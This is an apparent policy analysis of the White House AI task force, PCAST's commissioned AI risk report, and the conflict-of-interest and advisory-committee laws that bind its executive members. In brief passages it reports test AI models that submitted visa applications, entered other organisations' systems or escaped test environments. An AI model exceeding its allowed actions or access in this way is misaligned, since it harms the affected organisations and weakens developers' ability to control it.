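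Trump said at the lunch that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would choose someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. There is no sign that he considered PCAST for the job. It would have been an awkward choice, because two of its 13 advisers, Zuckerberg and Huang, had signed the accord and would have been overseeing their own promises. Kratsios attended the December meeting where the companies agreed their first deadlines, but in his role as director of OSTP.

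## The AI risk report commissioned in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, a new White House task force on AI decided to commission a report from PCAST on the technology's risks. This was the first publicly known request for Trump's second council to produce a study, almost seven months after he appointed its members.

Trump set up the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, within a week of his lunch for technology executives. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 3 October that the group would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump announced its leaders and duties the next day (Benbrook, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure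 (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Scientists are not on that list, so the PCAST report may be the force's main source of scientific advice.

### How the force works

All four leaders have other government jobs. In a CNBC interview on 16 October, Clayton described how they had divided the work. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) summarised the interview.

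| Leader | Main post | Responsibility on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the force, and leads a working group on the White House accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary at the Defense Department, in charge of technology | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency | Critical infrastructure |
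| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Michael has the most concrete task, which is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

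It is unclear how they would enforce this. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, but those agencies can only apply existing law. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan writes, citing Bloomberg's report of a White House account. So a company that reports an incident late might not break any law, though it would risk angering the White House.

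Kupor and other officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). This is plausible if a company hides a bad audit from its shareholders. But securities law protects investors, and most of the people an AI model could harm are not investors in the company that made it.

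The force adopted its charter at the meeting on 15 October. The White House said the force was formally established for 120 days at that meeting, so the 120 days are better counted from then, which gives 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would give 1 February. The charter does not appear to be public.

The force is supposed to make recommendations to Trump by the end of that period. Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies, though he said it was too early to know. He opposed detailed legislation, saying it would assume "a static set of knowledge" about a technology that keeps changing. He also said the force was not trying to write a "Ph.D. dissertation", which suggests it wants something short and practical from its advisers.

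The administration is divided on how much oversight it wants. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, are among those who have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael are more worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. The White House expects Clayton to bring the two groups together, but the PCAST study went to Sacks, who is firmly in the second group.

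### What the report is to cover

The AI task force asked PCAST to study three kinds of risk from AI. One is the threat to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, another concerns biosecurity and "dual-use applications", and the last is about the control of models and accountability for what they do. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported this from an announcement shared with Semafor. No more detailed list of questions seems to be public, so the scope has to be inferred from the usual meaning of these terms.

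Critical infrastructure includes electricity grids, water systems, hospitals and payment networks. AI models can find flaws in the software that runs them and write code to exploit those flaws. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, so the council would need to judge which side gains more, and when. Timing matters because a water utility may take months to install a fix that an attacker can get around in hours. The National Academies have already studied the subject in a rapid expert consultation, which concluded that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

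Biosecurity means preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms and toxins. "Dual-use" technology can do both good and harm. For example, a model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help someone design a poison. The main question is how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn from textbooks and the internet, and whether that person could carry out the laboratory work. The council would also have to consider which safeguards work without blocking useful medical research. The phrase "dual-use applications" could cover much more than biology, including chemistry and civilian technology with military uses.

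Model control is the technical question of whether developers can keep a model within the limits they set, notice when it exceeds them, and stop it. The visa case is a small example, and the test models that had entered other organisations' systems are more serious. Accountability is largely a legal question about who is responsible when a model causes harm: the developer, the business that deployed it or the person who instructed it. Sacks has already said that developers are liable for their products and that no new regulation is needed.

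The request leaves out jobs. Clayton said effects on workers and the economy would be reported to the Department of Labor instead. This is odd, because in March the White House had advertised American workers as the council's subject.

The request is also nearly the opposite of Biden's 2023 request, which concerned the uses of AI in research rather than its dangers. It is a demanding assignment for a council whose co-chair says that fear of AI is becoming a panic.

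### Who is writing it, and by when

Sacks is leading the work. Reuters lists among Clayton's comments that "David Sachs will lead a risk study", evidently misspelling Sacks's name. Clayton almost certainly meant the PCAST report, since Sacks co-chairs the council and the force is not known to have commissioned any other risk study.

His involvement also allows the council to take on the study without a change to the 2025 order. Under that order, the council responds to requests from the president or its co-chairs. The force is neither, but a co-chair can make the request himself.

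The White House does not appear to have named a working group or any staff to draft the report. The council still has no known executive director, so it is not clear who would organise the work.

Choosing Sacks could help because Trump, who has dismissed warnings from AI executives who want regulation, might take a warning from Sacks more seriously. The disadvantage is that whoever leads a study has a large say in which experts to hear and how to describe the uncertainty. Both choices matter a lot for risks that have not yet caused a disaster and may never cause one. Including people who disagree with Sacks in the working group would make the findings more convincing, whatever they were.

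The report has no public deadline, but the force presumably wants it before 12 February 2027. That would give the council less than four months to cover three difficult subjects, whereas Biden's council took almost six months from his request to its vote on AI in research. OSTP would have to give notice by 28 January for a public vote on 12 February.

The American Institute of Physics announced in its science policy newsletter, *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), that PCAST would hold its first meeting, more than seven months after Trump appointed the members. It is unclear whether the risk report was on the agenda.

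The council could also finish late, since its own mandate runs until September 2027. By then the force might no longer exist, and Trump might already have acted on its recommendations. Even a report delivered on 12 February would probably come too late to inform the minimum internal safety standards that the companies that signed the White House accord are due to have in place by 31 January.

There has been no sign of a request for public comment on the report. Under Biden, PCAST accepted written comments of up to ten pages and asked people not to use them for marketing. A similar invitation would be useful because hospitals, utilities and biology laboratories know things about these risks that AI companies do not.

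By early December, with 69 of the force's 120 days left, no draft, outline or list of contributors appeared to be public. Stan reported that the force's latest known step was the 3 December meeting where the six companies set their dates under the accord. The White House published those dates on X that evening.

### How well the members' expertise fits

The members are best prepared to answer parts of the questions on cybersecurity and model control. Those from the large AI, chip and cloud companies understand how developers test and release models, and how data centre operators can monitor or shut down what their customers run. DeWitte and Mumgaard work in energy, and Martinis knows about quantum computers, which could one day break the encryption that protects much of the internet.

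The group is well qualified to describe how AI systems are built and run, but running a technology company does not make someone an expert in the technology's risks. None of the 13 is mainly a computer security specialist or a researcher on how to keep AI under control, and none runs a hospital, a water system or a large electricity grid. Catz's law degree may help with accountability, but that subject needs a specialist in liability. When assessing model control, some members would also be judging their own companies' products.

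Trump evidently thinks highly of several of them as scientists and engineers. AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 12, 2026* (2026) carried a photograph of him presenting the National Medal of Science to Brin, Huang and Su, along with Elon Musk. But their work is in computing, so the honour does not help with the largest gap.

That gap is biosecurity. Critics complained in March that none of the 13 members was a biologist, and this matters more now that the force has chosen biosecurity as a subject. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the council needs people who know how hard the laboratory steps are. Without them, it could easily mistake a chatbot's fluent answer for a working method, or dismiss a dangerous answer because it looks incomplete. It also needs people who know the existing safeguards, such as the checks companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

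The council can get this help without new members, because its subcommittees and working groups can include outsiders. One on biosecurity could bring together a virologist, a specialist in laboratory safety and someone who has tested AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. Participants in the Biden council's online meeting on 22 May 2024 included officials from the government's cybersecurity agency and the National Security Council, according to the minutes (PCAST, 2024).

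Kearney also describes a 2025 National Academies report on the benefits and risks of AI in biotechnology. The report found that AI tools can improve biosecurity but that their misuse needs monitoring and mitigation. With limited time, the council could start from that report and the cybersecurity consultation and focus on what the newest models have changed.

Some of the evidence may be classified, particularly on biological weapons and foreign hackers. The February deadline leaves barely enough time to vet members and outside experts for security clearances. Clayton, who heads the intelligence community, could probably speed up access if he wanted the council to see this material. The public version of the report might then leave out some of the evidence for its conclusions.

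Trump could also fill some of the nine open seats. When he re-established the council, the White House said it would represent industry, academia and government. Adding a few biologists and security researchers would bring it closer to that description. Unlike outside experts, these new members would have a vote on the final text.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The federal government also gets advice on AI risk from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and its present name uses "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

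CAISSI is better equipped than PCAST to find out what a particular model can do, because its technical staff can test models directly, including for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. PCAST's unpaid members mostly have to rely on tests that others have run. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, but PCAST is better placed to consider how the government should respond to test results, and its reports go directly to the president.

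The Commerce Department also runs the administration's voluntary reviews of new models. Curi reported that the department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. CAISSI presumably does much of this work, since it specializes in testing advanced models.

The public can see little of how these reviews work. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping some details secret can be justified, because a precise account of a biological weapons test could be dangerous. But without the general rules, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or what happens if it fails. PCAST has a clear advantage here because it has to vote on its report in public.

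In November, the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), said the arrangement had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

CAISSI's independence was always limited, because it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. White House staff also have ordinary reasons to ask about test results, especially if a model is dangerous. But if political staff saw the results first, they could press the centre to soften or delay a finding, and outsiders might never know, because informal reporting leaves fewer records than a formal chain of command. The published details do not show that this has happened.

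The arrangement could also affect the PCAST report. As co-chair, Kratsios could ask the Commerce Department for CAISSI's test results. These would probably be the council's most useful evidence on all three subjects. If the council also published the test methods and CAISSI's conclusions where security allowed, readers could check whether either body had softened the findings.

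## Industry influence and the rules that limit it

Two federal laws limit how the technology executives on the council can use their seats. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs the council's membership, meetings and records. Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, a criminal conflict-of-interest law, applies to each member individually. Neither law covers an executive who calls the president on company business, so the laws' effect depends on how much of the executives' influence passes through the council.

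### How FACA works

A committee has to file a charter, a short document on its purpose, cost and membership, before it can meet. FACA also requires the committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and suited to the committee's task. Congress did not define "fairly balanced", and the requirement does not entitle any particular group to a seat.

The law also calls for "appropriate provisions" to stop special interests or the person who appoints the members from inappropriately influencing the advice. Influence by the appointer is hard to prevent on a presidential council. The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), written for Trump's first council, states that members "serve at the pleasure of the President", so he could dismiss anyone whose advice he disliked.

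A government employee called the designated federal officer must call or approve every meeting, approve the agenda and attend. The officer can also end a meeting when doing so is in the public interest. This prevents the members from running the council without government oversight, but it gives the administration control over when they meet and what they discuss.

Meetings are open unless the head of the responsible department, here the Secretary of Energy, closes them for a reason listed in a separate law, such as national security or trade secrets. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) gave 25 days' notice of an open meeting on 1 November 2024, with a livestream and some seats for visitors. Public minutes can also show how advisers plan to use their access to the president. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), co-chair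 Maria Zuber told colleagues that the council was well placed to argue for more research money because it had discussed AI with Biden several times.

Closed meetings leave a much smaller public record, and their notices can come so late that they are almost useless. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2023) announced a closed meeting at the White House on the day it took place. The Federal Register did not publish the notice for another closed White House meeting, held in October 2014, until February 2015.

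FACA also lets the public inspect the papers given to a committee, including drafts, unless freedom of information law allows the government to withhold them.

Subcommittees and working groups may meet in private if they report to the full council rather than advise the government directly, and if the council discusses their conclusions before adopting them. A working group could therefore draft the AI risk report in private, but it could not send the text directly to Jay Clayton's task force. The 2019 charter was stricter than FACA in opening subcommittee records to the public on the same terms as the council's own.

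The task force is exempt from FACA because all its members are federal officials. The PCAST study may be the only part of the task force's work that outsiders have a legal right to watch.

The council has not met yet. The administration cancelled its first meeting, scheduled for 6 November 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The Energy Department's website briefly listed 13 November as the new date, but the department withdrew it by email. The original announcement said that the council would advise the task force, so the risk study was probably on the agenda.

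The administration is not known to have given a reason for canceling the meeting. In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) linked the decision to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections three days earlier. The administration may have thought a televised meeting of technology billionaires would be awkward that week, but this is only a guess. The meeting does not appear to have been rescheduled.

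### Could someone sue over the membership?

Courts have rarely helped people who thought a committee was unbalanced. Judges disagree about whether "fairly balanced" is precise enough for a court to apply. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California decided that it was not, and dismissed a case from public health groups that wanted a voice on trade committees. In 1989 three appeals judges in Washington disagreed about a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One thought courts should not decide the question, one thought the committee was balanced enough, and one thought its makeup broke the law.

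The closest precedent is probably a 1983 case about Ronald Reagan's commission on government waste, which consisted largely of business executives. Groups representing poor families sued because the commission was likely to recommend cuts to food programmes. The appeals court in Washington let the commission stand, reasoning that executives were suited to its job of applying private-sector management methods to government.

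Trump's lawyers could say something similar about a technology council full of technology executives. But PCAST's remit is much wider than technology, and the 2025 order calls for "diverse perspectives", a phrase AERA quoted alongside the list of appointees. A judge could consider that wording when deciding what the council is for, even though nobody can enforce the order.

Plaintiffs sometimes win FACA cases. In *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that a commission on policing had violated the law because all its members came from law enforcement. The commission's report eventually came out with a notice about the violation. The attorney general had appointed that commission's members, but Trump chose PCAST's members himself. The Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies, does not apply to the president.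 A plaintiff would probably have to sue the Energy Department instead and expect a long argument about whether that was allowed.

The government could also argue that the council is incomplete because nine seats are still open. That defence weakens the longer the seats stay empty, and it would be weakest if the existing members approved a report on biosecurity without a biologist among them. Even then, the plaintiffs would more likely win access to documents or a disclaimer on the report's cover than a ban on using the report.

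### How the conflict-of-interest law works

Section 208 makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. It treats the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer as the employee's own. Giving advice counts as taking part, so council members can break this law even though they make no decisions. Only the Justice Department can prosecute violations, which carry a maximum penalty of one year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

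Conflict-of-interest law applies to special government employees but not to representatives, who also sit on some advisory committees. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union, and is expected to give partisan advice, while a special government employee is supposed to offer independent judgement. Agencies can abuse this distinction. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives, which exempted those experts from conflict-of-interest checks.

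The 13 members are almost certainly special government employees, but confirming this would require the present council's charter. Searches did not find one, though it should exist if the administration was ready to hold a meeting in November. Under the 2019 charter, all outside members "shall be appointed as special Government employees". There is slight doubt because the Federal Register text of the 2025 order describes the outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives". The Office of Government Ethics does not treat the word "representatives" as decisive. It looks at whether someone will speak for a group, and under the order members are to provide their own perspectives and expertise, with no group named for them to represent.

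The rest of this section assumes that the members are not representatives, who would be free to advise on their own companies' business.

How far section 208 restricts a member depends on how narrow the subject is.

| Subject | Example | Effect on a member who runs an affected company |
|---|---|---|
| Broad policy that affects many different groups | Whether the country should train more engineers | No restriction |
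| A general measure aimed at a defined class, such as one industry | A licensing rule for all makers of AI chips | The job alone is usually no obstacle, but a large shareholding is |
| A matter between named parties | A licence to sell one company's chips to one buyer | The member must stay out |

A member can take part in the second or third kind of matter with a waiver.

The exemption in the middle row of the table matters most for this council. A regulation from the ethics office lets members of advisory committees work on general measures that affect their employers, as long as the measures affect the employer only as part of a class. Without this exemption, the government could hardly ask anyone from an industry for advice about that industry.

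But the exemption covers a member's job, not their shares in the company. Separate exemptions for shares apply only to holdings worth up to tens of thousands of dollars. Huang, Zuckerberg, Michael Dell and Larry Ellison have most of their fortunes in companies they founded, so the job exemption leaves their largest financial interests uncovered. Trump's preference for founders over chief scientists therefore made section 208 a bigger obstacle for his council than for earlier ones.

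The government can waive the ban. For most federal employees, an official must first find that the financial interest is too small to affect their work, which would not be a plausible finding for a founder's stake. The test is easier for members of advisory committees: the official responsible for the appointment only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The White House would therefore be weighing its own need for advice against the conflict. It had already waived the ban for Sacks.

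The ethics officials base that decision on a financial disclosure form, which unpaid committee members normally file confidentially. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, though the government may remove some details. It is not known whether any of the 13 members has a waiver.

### Huang and chip exports to China

Chip exports show all three levels of the law at work, and Huang has a financial interest at each of them.

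The Commerce Department approved export licences covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba. It is unclear how many of the chips arrived.

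Each licence concerns a particular seller and buyer, so without a waiver, Huang and Lisa Su could not lawfully advise as council members on licences for their own companies, Nvidia and AMD. The same rule applies to investigations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an inquiry into chip diversion involving Nvidia. If the White House wanted the council's view of that inquiry, Huang would have to leave the discussion.

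PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that on 16 November the administration announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect three days later. It is a general export rule that names no company, like the licensing rule in the table. Huang's shares would still disqualify him. Even without them, he might not qualify for the job exemption, because Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips and a rule about such chips could affect it quite differently from a smaller maker.

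He would have more freedom if the council discussed how the United States should compete with China in science and technology generally. That subject affects universities, manufacturers, the armed forces and many others. He could argue there that American companies should stay in the Chinese market, as long as the discussion did not narrow to chip controls. Keeping the discussion broad would be hard, because the federal officer and the co-chairs would have to notice when it shifted from strategy to Nvidia's sales.

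Huang can still lobby as Nvidia's chief executive, as he did before joining the council, when he told Trump directly what he thought of the controls. As a special government employee, however, he may not represent a company before the government on a matter between named parties that he has worked on as an adviser. If he wants to keep pressing for Nvidia's licences, he has a good reason not to work on them at the council.

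Huang's most visible advice on chip sales to China has come outside the council. In early December, he defended licensed sales, arguing that restrictions could help China's Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Congressional investigators also held private interviews about Nvidia's China sales that week. Representative Gregory Meeks expects Huang and the company's general counsel to face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

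The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the licence figures public. Neither FACA nor section 208 would have done so, because the council had no part in the licences.

Events in November also showed how close Nvidia and Trump had become. Huang resigned mid-month after reports of an alleged affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that the board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and no security risk in his return. He also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

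Trump reportedly joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang, according to Mollman (2026) in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of planning by administration officials, who gave the company assurances. Congress was still due to continue its investigations, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations*.

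Nothing in these accounts suggests that Huang's seat on PCAST played a part. It is also unclear whether he kept the seat while he was out of his job. If he did, section 208 still applied to him because of his shares, which rose more than 30 percent the day he came back.

### Zuckerberg, state laws and the risk report

Zuckerberg would have more room to advise on federal preemption of state AI laws, because a law of the kind the White House proposed in March 2026 would affect every business that uses AI, as well as parents, artists, workers and state governments. If Kratsios or Sacks asked the council whether the country needs one set of AI rules, Zuckerberg could probably discuss the question, vote on the answer and sign the report without a waiver, even though Meta would save money by following one set of rules instead of fifty.

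A member's financial holdings are more likely to disqualify him when the advice concerns a narrower question. One part of the White House proposal would stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Few companies develop large models, so advice on that clause alone would concern a defined class that includes Meta, and Zuckerberg's shares in the company would disqualify him. Advice on whether the Justice Department should sue a particular state over a law that binds Meta would be narrower still.

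The law is therefore stricter about decisions on a single company than about national policy. This makes sense for preventing corruption, because a favour to one company is easier to hide and harder to justify than a national policy. But the rules don't reflect how much a company stands to gain, since a single preemption law could be worth more to Meta than any number of decisions specifically about the company.

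The November elections made such a law less likely, whatever the council advises. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent tests of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm, Sunil reports. Trump could still veto these bills, and he said after the elections that he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. For the next two years, the administration's lawsuits and funding decisions may matter more than legislative proposals. Section 208 would restrict Zuckerberg most on those lawsuits and funding decisions.

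The risk report covers both broad and narrow questions. Zuckerberg could help assess whether AI makes cyberattacks easier, since that concerns almost everyone who uses a computer. A recommendation about who should pay when an advanced model causes damage would be aimed mainly at developers, so he would need a waiver to work on that part. He should not help judge the incidents in which Meta's own models went beyond their tests.

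The council could divide the report into chapters and keep members away from those that affect their companies. This would be difficult in a working group of ten people who all know which company a paragraph is about. With so many members from AI, chip and cloud companies, it might also leave few people to write the chapter on model control. The White House would then be tempted to grant waivers to everyone, which would keep the expertise but remove most of the protection against conflicts of interest.

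If the council followed the rules, the public would see an agenda, a discussion by the full council, a vote and the minutes, but not Zuckerberg's disclosure form or the working group's meetings. People might not learn which chapters he had avoided unless the council told them. Publishing a list of waivers and withdrawals with the report would fix this and take almost no effort.

By contrast, Zuckerberg needed no waiver and gave no public notice when he drafted promises for the White House accord, because he was acting for Meta. Those promises covered much the same subject as the third part of the risk report. The table compares the council with the other ways he or Huang can influence policy.

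| Route | FACA | Section 208 | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open meeting of the full council | Applies | Applies | Notice, discussion, vote and minutes |
| Council working group | Applies only in part | Applies | Little until the full council takes up its work |
| Call, dinner or private meeting with the president as a company chief | Does not apply | Does not apply | Whatever the participants or the press reveal |
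| Public testimony to Congress | Does not apply | Does not apply | Everything said at the hearing |

Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot request records of the president's own conversations until at least five years after he leaves office.

### The case against executives on the council

Critics of the council mainly fear that its members will give self-interested advice and that a seat gives them access to power that others lack.

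The first fear is more convincing when it concerns subtle influence rather than open requests for favours. Huang is unlikely to ask for a licence in a livestreamed meeting, but members can suggest subjects, recommend experts, and decide which risks sound realistic. Section 208 hardly restricts this because it is all broad policy. Members can also do it without being dishonest, since people who have spent their lives building a technology company usually believe that what is good for the company is good for the country, and they may be slower than others to notice when it isn't.

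A council of science advisers can also make a company's preference look like a scientific finding. Zuckerberg's view of liability would carry more weight in a report to the president, next to the name of a Nobel Prize winner, than in a Meta publication. Most of the members have commercial interests of their own, so few could object as neutral parties.

The best research on whether conflicts of interest change advice is on the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers the votes of almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without financial ties, members with ties only to a drug's maker had about one and a half times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who sat on an advisory board only for the maker had about five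 times the odds.

This supports the critics, with some caveats. The members may have formed ties to a company because they already admired its drugs, so the ties need not have caused the votes. Most of them were doctors and academics who received modest payments. The company founders on PCAST have far more money at stake, but they will rarely vote on a single product.

An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (2006) is more reassuring. At least one member had disclosed a conflict of interest at 73 percent of the FDA drug committee meetings it examined. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs in most cases, but would not have changed the majority position in any vote. PCAST cannot count on the same protection, because it has few members without conflicts to outvote the rest.

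### The case for executives on the council

The best argument for including the executives is that their companies see what their most advanced models can do months before anyone outside. The government learned about the models that had escaped their test environments because the companies reported it. A risk report by people who had never trained or run a large model could easily recommend rules that don't work.

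This is a convincing reason to hear from the companies, but a weaker reason to give their chief executives a vote. The council can call witnesses, as Biden's council did, and a company's head of security probably knows more about a failed safeguard than its founder does. But a chief executive can order the company to share what it knows, which is an advantage if Zuckerberg or Huang does so.

Defenders can also argue that rivals check one another. Meta does not want Google to get special favours, and Su has reason to object if Huang proposes a rule that suits only Nvidia. Pham-Kanter's results fit this argument. FDA advisers with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors were no more likely to vote for the drug than those with no ties.

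Rivalry between council members can protect the public from favours to one company, but not from favours that all the rivals want. Nvidia and AMD both want to sell more chips to China. The most prominent opponent of such sales in the industry, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has no seat on the council. He said that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Most AI companies would also gain if preemption reduced the number of state rules. Members from outside the industry would do more to prevent favours to the industry as a whole, and the nine open seats leave room for them.

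The last argument in the council's favour is that it is more open than private calls. The rules clearly support this, because the council is subject to requirements for notices and minutes and to a conflict-of-interest law, none of which apply to a telephone call. But the council has not yet held a public meeting, so the public has not benefited from this openness.

Technology executives have also made frequent use of private channels to the administration, and Amodei, Musk and Altman have all had access to Trump without being council members. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet Trump's advisers in August 2026 to discuss voluntary safety tests, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Two of those four companies had nobody on the council. Before the September luncheon, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds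 more Washington meetings*, expected the visiting executives to be welcomed warmly rather than reprimanded.

The companies also have an official way to advise the government outside PCAST. *Stanford, NVIDIA, AMD Leaders Join DOE Office of Science Advisory Committee* (Collins, 2026) reported that people from Nvidia and AMD had joined a committee that advises the Energy Department's science office. It was published the month before Trump made his PCAST appointments.

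Private access seems valuable. In *All the President's Friends*, Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang (2020) used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 to study companies whose executives met senior officials. After the meetings, the companies' shares tended to do better than expected, and there was some evidence that the companies won more government contracts. Successful companies may get more invitations, so the study cannot prove that the meetings caused these gains. But it shows that such access was common under Obama, when the council was busy and full of academics.

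The fear of privileged access therefore looks overstated as an objection to the council in particular. A seat seems to have given Huang and Zuckerberg little new access, and it placed them under a criminal law that does not apply to Amodei or Musk. Removing the executives from the council would not affect their access by telephone. The fear of one-sided advice is better founded, because although the council has yet to meet, almost all of its members so far come from the industry.
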